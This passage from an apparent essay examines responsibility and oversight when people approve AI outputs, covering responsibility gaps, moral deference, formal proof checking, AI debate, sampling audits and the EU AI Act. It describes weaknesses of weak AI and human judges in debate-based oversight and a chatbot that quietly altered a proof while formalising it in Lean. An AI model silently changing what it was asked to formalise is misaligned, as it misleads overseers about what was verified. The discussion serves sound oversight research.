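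Even when the engineer has reviewed a change, a bare approval doesn't show what she is vouching for. It could be the change, the agent, or only the check she made herself. Her colleagues may assume she is vouching for the change, a claim she couldn't defend. She would do better to write, "I read the 150 lines that issue refunds and relied on the agent's record for the rest." She could defend that statement, and readers would know she hadn't examined the other 3,850 lines.

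## What the approver is responsible for

Suppose the refunds fail, and several hundred customers lose money before anyone notices. The engineer can say which lines she read and why she merged the change, but the customers may also want to know whether they can blame her. In the sense used here, a person is responsible for something if it is fitting to resent her for it, or to be grateful to her if it turned out well. Someone can cause harm without being responsible for it if she had no way of knowing what she was doing.

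### The responsibility gap

When an ordinary machine injures someone, people usually blame the manufacturer for building it badly or the operator for misusing it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this way of assigning blame fails for machines that learn. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control what such a machine will do, so blaming either seems unfair, and the machine can't take the blame itself. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

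Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of April, a Black woman who applies for a management job at a company with a fully automated hiring system. The system ranks her last because of her race and gender. They compare her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to blame. Many people helped to build and install the system that harmed April, so it seems unjust for her to have nobody to blame either. There is also a practical problem, since people are likely to take less care if nobody can blame them.

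One might expect the blame to fall on the developers or on whoever bought the system. Baum and colleagues doubt that it usually can. When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to say whose fault a decision was, and easy for each of them to point to the others. Testers may miss a bias because they have no data on, say, applicants' sexual orientation, or because the overall statistics look fine. The system may even be the least biased that anyone could build and still treat a few people unfairly, in which case its developers have done nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues conclude that when the stakes are high, a person should usually see each recommendation and make the final decision. (They allow exceptions where there is no time for this, as in some driving emergencies.)

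### Herbert and April

In their example, this person is Herbert, the company's human resources manager. The system now only makes recommendations, and Herbert rejects April because it recommends rejecting her. The system is biased against Black women, but because it is accredited, Herbert justifiably believes that it is unbiased.

Philosophers commonly accept an epistemic condition on responsibility. As Baum and colleagues state it, someone is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions. Suppose a woman flips a switch, which turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. She knows that she is turning on the light but could not have known that she was electrocuting anyone, so she is responsible only for turning on the light, although she did both with one movement of her finger. Similarly,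 Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her.

By the same reasoning, the engineer is responsible for merging the 4,000 lines. If she couldn't have found the fault in twenty minutes, she isn't directly responsible for sending refunds to the wrong accounts.

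This seems right about a single decision, but approvers usually make many. Suppose Herbert learns that even good hiring systems let race or gender decide roughly one rejection in a hundred, and he approves 300 rejections a year. If these errors are independent, the chance that he discriminates against nobody that year is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Although he still can't know that he is wronging April, he can know that he is almost certainly wronging someone. He can therefore be responsible for running that risk, and blameworthy if running it was unreasonable.

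Baum and colleagues propose giving Herbert an explanation of each recommendation. If he sees that the system gave weight to April's university, hobbies and zip code, he may notice that the university is historically Black and the neighbourhood mainly Black. He can then check how the system rates otherwise similar candidates. But this works only if the explanation correctly identifies what influenced the system. A plausible but false explanation, like the one in Peters's example about prisoners, would make Herbert more confident without putting him in a position to know what he was doing.

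### When the approver and the system disagree

In a second version of the story, Herbert reads the ten highest-ranked applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, earned excellent grades at Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three without giving a reason. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's own reasons for choosing her are good but not conclusive, and he can't tell which explanation is true.

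Baum and colleagues say that either choice would be arbitrary. Herbert can't tell whether keeping April would help the company, so he couldn't reliably sabotage the company even if he wanted to. They infer that he isn't directly responsible for his decision.

One could reply that siding with the system isn't arbitrary if it has a better track record than Herbert in similar cases. With the earlier figures of 90% for the system and 70% for the approver, the system was right in about 79% of disagreements. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a track record can mitigate the problem, but add that it won't help if Herbert and the system have equally good records, and that it can be hard to find out who has been right about job applicants.

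This is a large concession, because it limits the charge of arbitrariness to cases where the records are equal or unknown. Even then, Herbert may have a reason to prefer one option. If keeping April as a candidate means only one more interview, and excluding her might unfairly deny her the job, he should probably keep her.

However, a good record doesn't show that he would be treating April fairly. Suppose that Black women make up 5% of applicants, and that the system is right about 52% of them and 92% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is

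0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90.

If Herbert is right about 70% of applicants in every group, he should generally side with the system, but not in April's case. If he knows only the overall figure, he can reasonably follow the system, and he will discriminate against her without being able to know it. The track-record reply therefore shows that his choice needn't be arbitrary, but it doesn't show that he is responsible for discriminating.

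Baum and colleagues also argue that a recommendation without an explanation is pointless when the approver agrees with it and undermines his responsibility when he disagrees. But as in the engineer's case, agreement and disagreement are both informative if he and the system make different mistakes. If he could have passed April's application to a colleague for a closer look and didn't bother, he is responsible for that, even if he couldn't have resolved the disagreement himself.

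### Agreeing to approve what one cannot check

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people still blame him for the crash because he chose to drink before driving. Fischer and Ravizza call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. In Baum and colleagues' terms, the driver is indirectly responsible for the crash because he is directly responsible for losing control. A person can also be indirectly responsible for what she does in ignorance if she didn't do enough to stay informed.

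The engineer's ignorance may result from her own decision to approve payments code in twenty minutes. Suppose she volunteered because the role came with a bonus, although she knew that some changes ran to thousands of lines, and then let her colleagues believe that she read them all. If she misses a fault, the lack of time is a poor excuse, even if nobody could have found the fault in twenty minutes, because she accepted that limit for her own benefit and hid from her colleagues that she couldn't read every change.

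An approver can be responsible for a fault she couldn't have specifically foreseen, as long as she could have foreseen one of roughly that kind. The same is true of the drunk driver, who can't foresee which pedestrian he will hit but can foresee that kind of accident. Someone who approves unread code can foresee that some of it will be faulty. She therefore can't excuse herself with an argument like the one Baum and colleagues use to excuse developers and employers, who often can't foresee a system's particular harmful outputs.

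The argument about the best possible system is more convincing, because taking a foreseen risk can be reasonable. If faults are rare and easy to repair, it may be sensible for the engineer to merge changes based on the agent's record. The customers would still be entitled to their money, but they would have no good reason to resent the engineer.

An employer can also leave an approver with no acceptable alternative. Suppose the engineer asked for a second reviewer, her manager refused, and she would have lost her job if she had stopped approving changes. How far this excuses her depends on the harm she could foresee. It is a good excuse for letting through a rounding error, but not for approving software she believes will give hospital patients the wrong dose. In the refund case, most of the blame belongs to the manager, who knew about the risk and could have reduced it.

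Even then, if the engineer could safely have noted that she had read only 150 lines and chose not to, she is responsible for the smaller wrong of giving her colleagues a false impression, although not for the time limit.

### How blame moves to the wrong people

Baum and colleagues see an advantage in human approvers being easy to identify when something goes wrong. But an approver may get the blame just for that reason, as M. C. Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system she had little control over fails, and this protects the system and its makers.

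In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car was involved in a fatal accident in Arizona. An operator was supposed to intervene in an emergency, and Baum and colleagues call the operator the most salient candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. That month, *The Times* reported in a headline that the car was "not to blame". An operator can be at fault, for example by not watching the road. The term "moral crumple zone" applies when the blame is out of proportion to the control the operator had.

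The payments company could create a moral crumple zone without meaning to. If it requires a named engineer to approve every change and gives her twenty minutes, its records will link her name to the faulty refunds but probably won't include the name of whoever set the time limit.

A person can also escape blame he deserves by hiding behind a system. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this "agency laundering" in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Roughly, someone launders his agency when he has a technology or process make a decision and so keeps others from demanding that he account for his part in it. Suppose a director wants to hire fewer people over fifty. He buys a screening system trained on the company's past decisions because he knows those decisions favoured the young, and he tells rejected applicants that the algorithm found better candidates. He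 has chosen to discriminate by age, but the applicants see only a technical result.

Delegating a decision isn't enough to count as laundering. If the director told applicants what the system measured and why he chose it, and dealt with their complaints, he would still be accountable for using it.

Human approval can make agency laundering easier. If the director has a recruiter approve every shortlist, he can tell anyone who complains that a person reviewed the decision, which draws attention away from his choice of system. If the bias later comes to light, the recruiter may become the crumple zone. But she can also launder her own agency by telling a candidate "the system ranked you eleventh" when she was free to change the list.

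### Whether a bare approval gives meaningful control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what it takes for people to remain in control of such systems and responsible for what they do. They build on Fischer and Ravizza's work and set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
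- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and appreciates that others may fittingly hold her responsible for its effects.

The system here can include the people who work with it, so the engineer's approvals count towards tracking if they depend on whether the output is faulty. If she approves everything, the system responds to faults no better than the agent would alone. If she resembles Approver B in the earlier example, who stopped 60 of 100 faulty outputs, the system responds considerably better. An approval without comment looks the same in both cases.

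A bare approval does not satisfy the tracing condition either, because it identifies who approved the output but does not show that they understand the system. The engineer may know the agent's overall record but not how often it fails on long changes. Someone at the agent's developer may know that failure rate but not know that the company uses the agent for refunds.

A company might meet both conditions without having anyone approve individual changes. For example, it could use automatic tests that reliably stop faulty refunds, and put them under a director who understands their limits and accepts responsibility for the results. Baum and colleagues are less optimistic that this would secure responsibility for fully autonomous systems. They want someone to be responsible for the particular decision, not just for the arrangement that produced it. For refunds, having the director responsible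 for the arrangement is probably enough, but April may reasonably want someone to have made a decision about her.

### What an approver owes the person she decides about

*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) defends something like April's wish. It argues that people who make decisions about others owe them due consideration, which means deciding in a way that responds to their moral claims. A judge who flips a coin to decide whether to grant bail wrongs the defendant, even if she admits how she decided.

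Part of this duty concerns evidence. Suppose a defendant's long criminal record gives him a high score on an accurate test of the risk that he will reoffend. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have since removed it. The test can't take this into account, but the judge would wrong him if she ignored it. Approvers also have to set some evidence aside. An employer shouldn't count an applicant's race against her even if it correlates with performance. Other duties concern what to do once approvers know the facts, such as giving weight to an employer's promise to one of the candidates.

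Grant and colleagues also argue that a moral agent must make certain decisions personally, by thinking about the other person's claims. They imagine software copies of jurors that use the same rules and reach the same verdicts as the jurors would have. The jurors could go home, and the verdicts would be just as accurate. They think replacing the jurors would still be wrong, because no fellow citizen would have taken direct responsibility for the decision to punish.

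Someone who cares only about correct verdicts won't be persuaded by the juror example. But the duty of consideration would explain something about Herbert that the epistemic condition leaves out. If he rejects April without looking at her application, he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, but he does know that he hasn't considered her. If he owed her consideration, he is responsible for failing to give it, and he would be equally responsible if the system had rejected her for excellent reasons. April could then blame him for that failure, although not for the discrimination itself.

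Whether employers owe applicants this much is debatable. Grant and colleagues' main examples of personal consideration involve closer or weightier relationships, such as juror and defendant or financial adviser and client. The duty also seems to apply less naturally to the engineer, because a code change isn't a decision about any particular customer. She should take care not to harm customers, but it would be odd for one to complain that she hadn't considered him personally.

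Adding a human approver doesn't guarantee consideration for the person the decision affects. Grant and colleagues say that if the approver defers to the system without further thought, the decision might as well be automatic. But a judge who carefully examines a defendant's circumstances can consult an opaque system and still give him full consideration. They decline to say much about the cases in between, where most approvals probably fall.

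Suppose a recruiter has five hours to review 300 applications. She could spend a minute on each, or ten minutes on each of 30 borderline applications and none on the other 270. The second method might catch more of the AI system's mistakes. But if she owes consideration to every applicant, she can't make up for ignoring 270 of them by being thorough with the rest. The company would have to give her more time, or show that a minute is enough.

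### Whether human judgement is any less opaque

Grant and colleagues also face the argument, which Peters tried to answer, that human decisions are just as opaque as AI decisions. If opacity is an objection to relying on an AI system, it seems an equally good objection to relying on a doctor or a judge.

They accept much of this, including that a reason to suspect people will use bad evidence is a reason not to rely on their judgement. But they point out that instead of relying on human judgement or an opaque model, people can use a model simple enough for them to read its rules. They cite research in which simple models often predicted outcomes better than human experts, and about as well as opaque models. They add that people differ relevantly from an opaque system if they have even a modest ability to tell what evidence they are responding to.

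This is a good answer for tasks such as predicting from a few facts whether someone will reoffend. It helps less with a 4,000-line change, since nobody has a simple, readable formula for writing payments code. A simple model also can't give anyone personal consideration, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. So a readable model might be the fairest way to assess the evidence about April, but a person would still have to decide what to do with the result.

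### Approving a moral judgement

Some outputs include moral claims. Suppose the agent finds that the old code overcharged 8,000 customers by 40 cents each, and that hardly anyone has noticed. It recommends repaying them all because it would be wrong to keep the money. The payments would cost more to process than the $3,200 the company owes. A manager can't decide whether the company ought to do this, but she approves it because she thinks the agent is usually right about such things.

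Few people would object to the manager relying on the agent for the number of customers. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, explains that relying on a moral claim can also be harmless if one uses it as evidence about the facts. In an example he takes from Philip Nickel, a man asks his mother whether to lend money to a friend who is addicted to heroin, and she advises against it for now. If the son knows that he and his mother share the same values, he can take her advice as a sign that the loan would help the friend avoid facing his addiction. The manager can't easily do this, because she may not know what values lie behind the agent's recommendation. She forms a moral belief solely because the agent stated it, which is the kind of deference many philosophers find troubling.

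One explanation of the problem is that the manager lacks moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) argues that understanding why something is right involves several abilities, including the ability to explain it in one's own words and to reach the right conclusion in similar cases. If the manager understood why the company should repay these customers, she could also work out what it owes people who have closed their accounts. She can't work this out from the agent's verdict alone.

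Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, thinks a lack of understanding can't fully explain the problem with moral deference. He describes Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it but is bad at explaining why it is right. She seems admirable even though she lacks much of what Hills requires. He contrasts her with Gary, who looks up every moral question in an imaginary app called Google Morals. Gary's wish to do right is a virtue, but if he gives money away because the app tells him to, his giving doesn't show that he is generous. Howell objects that beliefs like Gary's are largely isolated from his character. Hills replies that such a belief may fit well with a person's other moral beliefs, or be a first step towards beliefs that fit together better.

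Enoch (2014) takes the opposite side in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, and so must sometimes defer to a moral expert. Suppose the manager answers 60% of questions like this one correctly and the agent answers 80% correctly. By deferring, she halves her risk of doing wrong, from 40% to 20%. It would be hard to justify doubling the risk to other people just to make up her own mind.

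People also have ordinary reasons for seeking moral advice. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) points out that they may be biased by their own interests or less practised than someone else at recognising unfairness. If the manager's bonus depends on profits, she has reason to distrust her feeling that 40 cents doesn't matter.

But the argument from risk depends on figures that would be very hard to obtain, because no later event will show whether the company owed the money. Howell suggests that people can build up a record of how well an adviser answers moral questions they are able to judge, and then rely on the adviser for questions they can't. This assumes that the adviser is equally good at both, which is doubtful if a system's developers have trained it to give answers that people like.

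A manager deciding whether to forgive a customer's debt might owe him personal consideration. If she deferred to an AI agent without thinking about him, she could make the right result more likely but still wrong him. She could avoid this by considering his circumstances first, and deferring only if she still thought the agent was more likely to be right than she was.

Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless, but thinks it is generally worse to keep a moral belief on someone's word than to acquire it that way. It isn't strange for someone to still rely on a friend's word after twenty years for where arctic foxes live, but it is more disappointing if that is still his only reason for thinking it wrong to hunt them to extinction. Similarly, the manager may reasonably defer if she has to decide about the repayments tonight. But if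 she approves similar recommendations every month for years without asking why they are right, she is neglecting a question that her job repeatedly gives her the chance to think about.

### Whether deference earns credit

Suppose the company did owe its customers the money, so the manager did the right thing. Hills would still say that her act lacked moral worth, because she didn't act on the reasons that made it right. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest, and only the first one's act has moral worth. Hills adds someone who gives the right change only because he was told it was right. His motives may be good, but he too isn't responding to what makes it right.

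Howell disagrees, at least about the act. In his example, Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. The priest's word explains how she knows this, but it isn't her reason for being honest. If the manager is like Sally, she repays the customers because it would be wrong to keep their money. Sliwa likewise thinks that acts based on moral testimony can have moral worth.

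The two sides may be giving credit for different things. Someone can want to do whatever is right, or can care about the particular thing that makes an act right, such as returning money to the people it belongs to. Enoch uses this distinction to explain why moral deference seems odd even when justified, since the emotions connected with moral judgements are usually about the particular thing. The manager deserves some credit for wanting to do right, especially as it cost the company money, but she didn't see what the company owed its customers, so she deserves no credit for that.

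How much credit she deserves for wanting to do right also depends on why she trusted the agent. If she had good reason to think it gave sound moral advice, and would have stopped following it if she had learned otherwise, her deference was a sensible way of trying to do right. But if she would have approved whatever it recommended, including keeping the money, it was only by luck that she treated the customers rightly.

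## What oversight would have to change

The engineer's difficulties come largely from how her company set up the review. It gives her twenty minutes to review more code than she can read in that time, and a button that records only that she approved. The company could make part of the code change checkable, have someone approve the agent's use for a class of tasks instead of each change, or test its reviewers and equip them better. Each option would give the approver different reasons for approving, and each would leave something unchecked.

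### Proofs that a machine can check

Suppose the algebraic geometry proof sent to the journal editor is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. If the proof passes the check, she has a first-order reason to believe the theorem, even though she can't follow the argument. She now has to trust the checking software instead of the AI system that wrote the proof.

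Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose the payments company asks for a proof that no refund its program issues exceeds the original payment. The proof could be flawless even if the program refunds a $50 payment twice, since neither refund exceeds $50. If the company asks instead for a proof that the refunds for a payment never add up to more than the payment, a program that never refunds anybody will pass. A person who knows what refunds are for can spot both gaps, but a proof checker can't, because it only checks the code against the statement.

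In October 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians a lot to check when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement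 that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

Even specialists were soon in the engineer's position. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, thought seven were relevant and found only one that Lean had verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found just reading the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had come closer to this in August, when it published ten results. The model formalized every argument, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical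 computer science*. That document is 249 pages long, but someone who only wants to know whether the results are true can concentrate on the formal statements and let Lean check the proofs.

A formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple theorem, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

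is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot quietly used the correct one, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but anyone who took this as confirmation of the written proof would believe that p(0) is −1, when it is 1.

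Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest statement in Lean needs five and so proves slightly less. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, though not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

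The paper also argues that no general procedure can translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This limit applies to methods meant to work for every text, so a geometer can still compare one theorem with its formal version. That comparison is all the editor needs if she only wants to know whether the theorem is true. If she plans to publish the written proof so that others can learn from it, she still needs a referee to read it. She also has to find out whether the result is new and worth publishing.

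This approach works only where someone can write down exactly what counts as correct. Nobody has a formal definition of the ten best applicants, so the recruiter can't ask for a proof that her shortlist is correct.

### Critics and debates

When no automated test can check an output, another AI system may be able to point out its errors. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, a person or a model, decides between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find an error alone will recognise it when one of the systems points it out.

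*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results on debate, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, when the debaters had no hidden text to read, debate didn't consistently do better than letting judges answer alone.

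Carro and colleagues' own experiment gave the debaters no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three short arguments about a scientific or technological development, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever been in service. The researchers divided 507 people among five versions of the experiment and chose them so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants picked one of two statements before and after the debate. Others talked instead to a single adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true. AI judges also read the debates, and the table includes three judges that started without an implanted belief.

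| Judge and type of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people is real but modest, since guessing would give 50%. Each version had only about a hundred participants, so the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The groups also started with different scores. The results for AI judges are a warning to any company that plans to have a cheap model judge debates instead of its engineers.

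Elasky (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offers an explanation for such mixed results, based on coding and logic tasks whose answers a program can verify. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check instead of testimony to summarise. In the pairings where debate failed, the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken. A critic can therefore give a judge first-order reasons, but only if the judge examines what the critic points to. Otherwise the judge is deferring to a second source, which may be no more reliable than the judge.

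Elasky also found that one independent critique gave most of the benefit and that rebuttals made no measurable difference. This suits the engineer, who has no time for a long debate. A critic might write, "Line 1,877 rounds the refund before converting it into yen." She could check that line in a minute, and if the critic is right, she has a first-order reason to hold the change back.

Another approach is to have two AI advisers settle their disagreement step by step and show the judge how they did it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but two stronger judges did slightly worse. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. Advisers may also agree because they share a mistake.

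Showing people more of an AI system's work may not improve their judgment. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. With only its search results and the quotations it selected, they were right 73.3% of the time. Also seeing its reasoning and verdict helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain. A single round of debate didn't help either.

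The quotations let people assess the evidence for themselves instead of following the verdict. But in a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. A company that introduces such a tool would have to keep testing whether it helps.

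No critic or debater covers everything. If the critic's review doesn't mention how the code stores card numbers, the engineer can't tell whether the critic checked that and found no fault or didn't check it.

### Approving a class of tasks

The company could also ask a director to approve the agent's use for a class of tasks, such as changes of under 200 lines that don't touch payments, instead of approving each change. The approval would be on condition that experts thoroughly check a random sample of those changes.

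The arithmetic is simple. If a share p of the changes in this class is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5%, the chance that 59 checks find no error is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if experts check 59 changes and find no error, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. In general, it needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

checks without an error.

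| Error rate the company wants to rule out | Checks needed, with no error found |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 |

The company has to choose the number of checks in advance. If it keeps checking until it gets 59 clean results in a row, almost any agent will pass eventually. Even a good agent can easily fail the test, since one with a 2% error rate has only about a 30% chance of getting through 59 checks without an error. The company could plan to allow one error, but it would then need 93 checks to support the same claim.

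The sample has to come from the class of changes the director is approving. In the agent's log, one change in ten was long, and the agent was much less reliable on those. A random sample of 59 from the whole log would contain about six long changes, which is too few to say much about them. The checkers also have to be good at finding faults. If they find only 80% of faults, 59 clean checks support the claim that the error rate is below 6.25%, rather than below 5%.

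Checking takes longest for the changes that worry the engineer most. If a short change takes an hour to check, 299 checks take 299 hours. If a 4,000-line change takes a week, even 59 checks take more than a year. The company may reasonably conclude that it can approve the agent for short changes but not long ones.

This gives the director a better source-based reason than the engineer had, because the director knows how strong the reason is and who marked the cases. Nobody has a first-order reason to approve a change outside the sample. The company accepts that some of these changes will be faulty and plans to repair them.

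Experts could apply this kind of sampling to OpenAI's mathematics release. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, but that isn't an error rate, because about half of the results came out without full verification, according to Fakti. If experts checked 59 randomly chosen unformalised results, readers would learn more about the rest than they can from reactions to whichever ones experts happened to read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, Infobae reports. Knowing which kinds of problem the model fails on would help people judge when to rely on it.

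A company can combine sampling with individual review by sending people only the cases where the system's confidence is low. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. When they kept its high-confidence verdicts and used people's majority verdicts for the other 280 sentences (15%), overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people could see the fact-checker's evidence. This worked because the system's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, which a company would have to confirm for its own system.

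Sampling is a poor defence against rare disasters. Suppose one change in 10,000 exposes every customer's card number. A random sample of 299 changes has about a 3% chance of including such a change, so the agent would probably pass a test meant to show that its error rate is below 1%. If each disaster costs $20 million, this fault costs $2,000 per change on average, which could be far more than all the ordinary faults together. Ruling it out by sampling would take almost 30,000 clean checks. The company would do better to prevent the agent's code from reaching card numbers.

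Sampling also depends on the system staying the same. If the company merges 40 changes a week and the supplier updates the model every week, the company can't complete 59 checks on any version. Even if updates were rarer, the company would be slow to notice a decline. Suppose the error rate jumps to 10% and experts check five changes a week. They would need 29 checks, or nearly six weeks, for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty change. By then the company would have merged more than 200 changes, about 20 of them faulty. The company therefore needs advance notice of updates, and should return to individual review until it has tested the new version.

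In the recruiter's case, experts could interview a random sample of the applicants the system rejected. This would reveal some good candidates the firm would otherwise miss. It wouldn't settle who would have done the job best, and if each applicant is owed consideration, even an accurate sample doesn't provide it to those left out.

### Testing and equipping the approver

If the company keeps individual approvals, it should measure how well its reviewers tell faulty changes from sound ones. It can mix changes with known faults in with the real ones and record how many the reviewers stop. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The company also has to count how many sound changes the reviewers reject, since d′ depends on both rates.

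If a reviewer stops 29 planted faults in a row, then by the same sampling formula the company can be 95% confident that she catches more than 90% of faults like these. At one planted fault a week, the test takes more than half a year. A team of ten, each given one a week, would reach 29 in three weeks, but the result would describe the team's average and could hide one member who approves everything.

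Planted faults have to resemble the agent's real ones. Clumsy fakes make reviewers look better than they are, and reviewers may learn to look for planted faults instead of real ones. The best source is probably the agent's own past mistakes. The company must also make sure a planted fault can't reach customers if the reviewer approves it.

Testing gives the engineer no reason to approve a particular change, but it shows her colleagues how much they can rely on her approval. It may also show the company that she needs more time. She read 150 lines of refund code in her twenty minutes, and at that pace the whole change would take her nearly nine hours. The company could require the agent to split its work into smaller changes, but this helps only if each reviewer also has less code to review in total.

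The engineer also needs the authority to refuse. If her manager will merge the change whatever she decides, her approval can't depend on the code in any way that affects what gets merged. The same is nearly true if she can refuse but doing so harms her career. A company that counts merged changes when it assesses her work should at least not count a justified refusal against her.

The person approving an output should also be able to answer that she cannot judge it. Jain and colleagues gave people such an option, but asked them to try to avoid it and marked it as wrong. That is sensible in an experiment about accuracy, but in practice it would push people to guess. There is some evidence that people know when they are guessing. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 61.3% of judgements after a debate were right. The figure was 75.0% for judgements where people rated their confidence at 85 or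 more out of 100, but these made up only 27.6% of the total.

This option works only if the company has people who can take over the other 72.4%, or is willing to leave those changes unmerged. If the engineer marks most long changes "unable to judge" and nobody has time to take them over, her manager will soon ask her to stop. One in four confident judgements was also wrong, so even the changes she is confident about would need checking.

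Finally, the company could replace the bare approval with a signed statement of what the approver checked. The engineer might write that she read 150 lines, that the agent got 68 of 100 long changes right, and that she did not check how the code stores card numbers. The statement gives her no new reason to believe that the change is sound, but if something goes wrong, it shows what the company knew when it went ahead.

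Such statements can also reveal a gap that no single approval would, for example if reviewers state in a hundred approvals that nobody checked the card numbers. But reviewers may start pasting in the same sentences every time, so the company should occasionally ask one of them to show what she read. OpenAI gave a similar kind of statement when it described its manuscripts as raw research data and warned that unformalised results could contain errors. A warning about the whole collection is less helpful than a statement about each manuscript, because a reader needs to know whether anyone has checked the one she is reading.

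### What European law requires

Two European laws bear on whether it is enough for an approver to act only on source-based reasons. Neither has much relevance to the engineer, because refund software isn't normally high-risk under the AI Act and a code change isn't a decision about a particular person. They matter more to the recruiter, who approves ten names out of 300.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those that filter job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

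These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws regulate.

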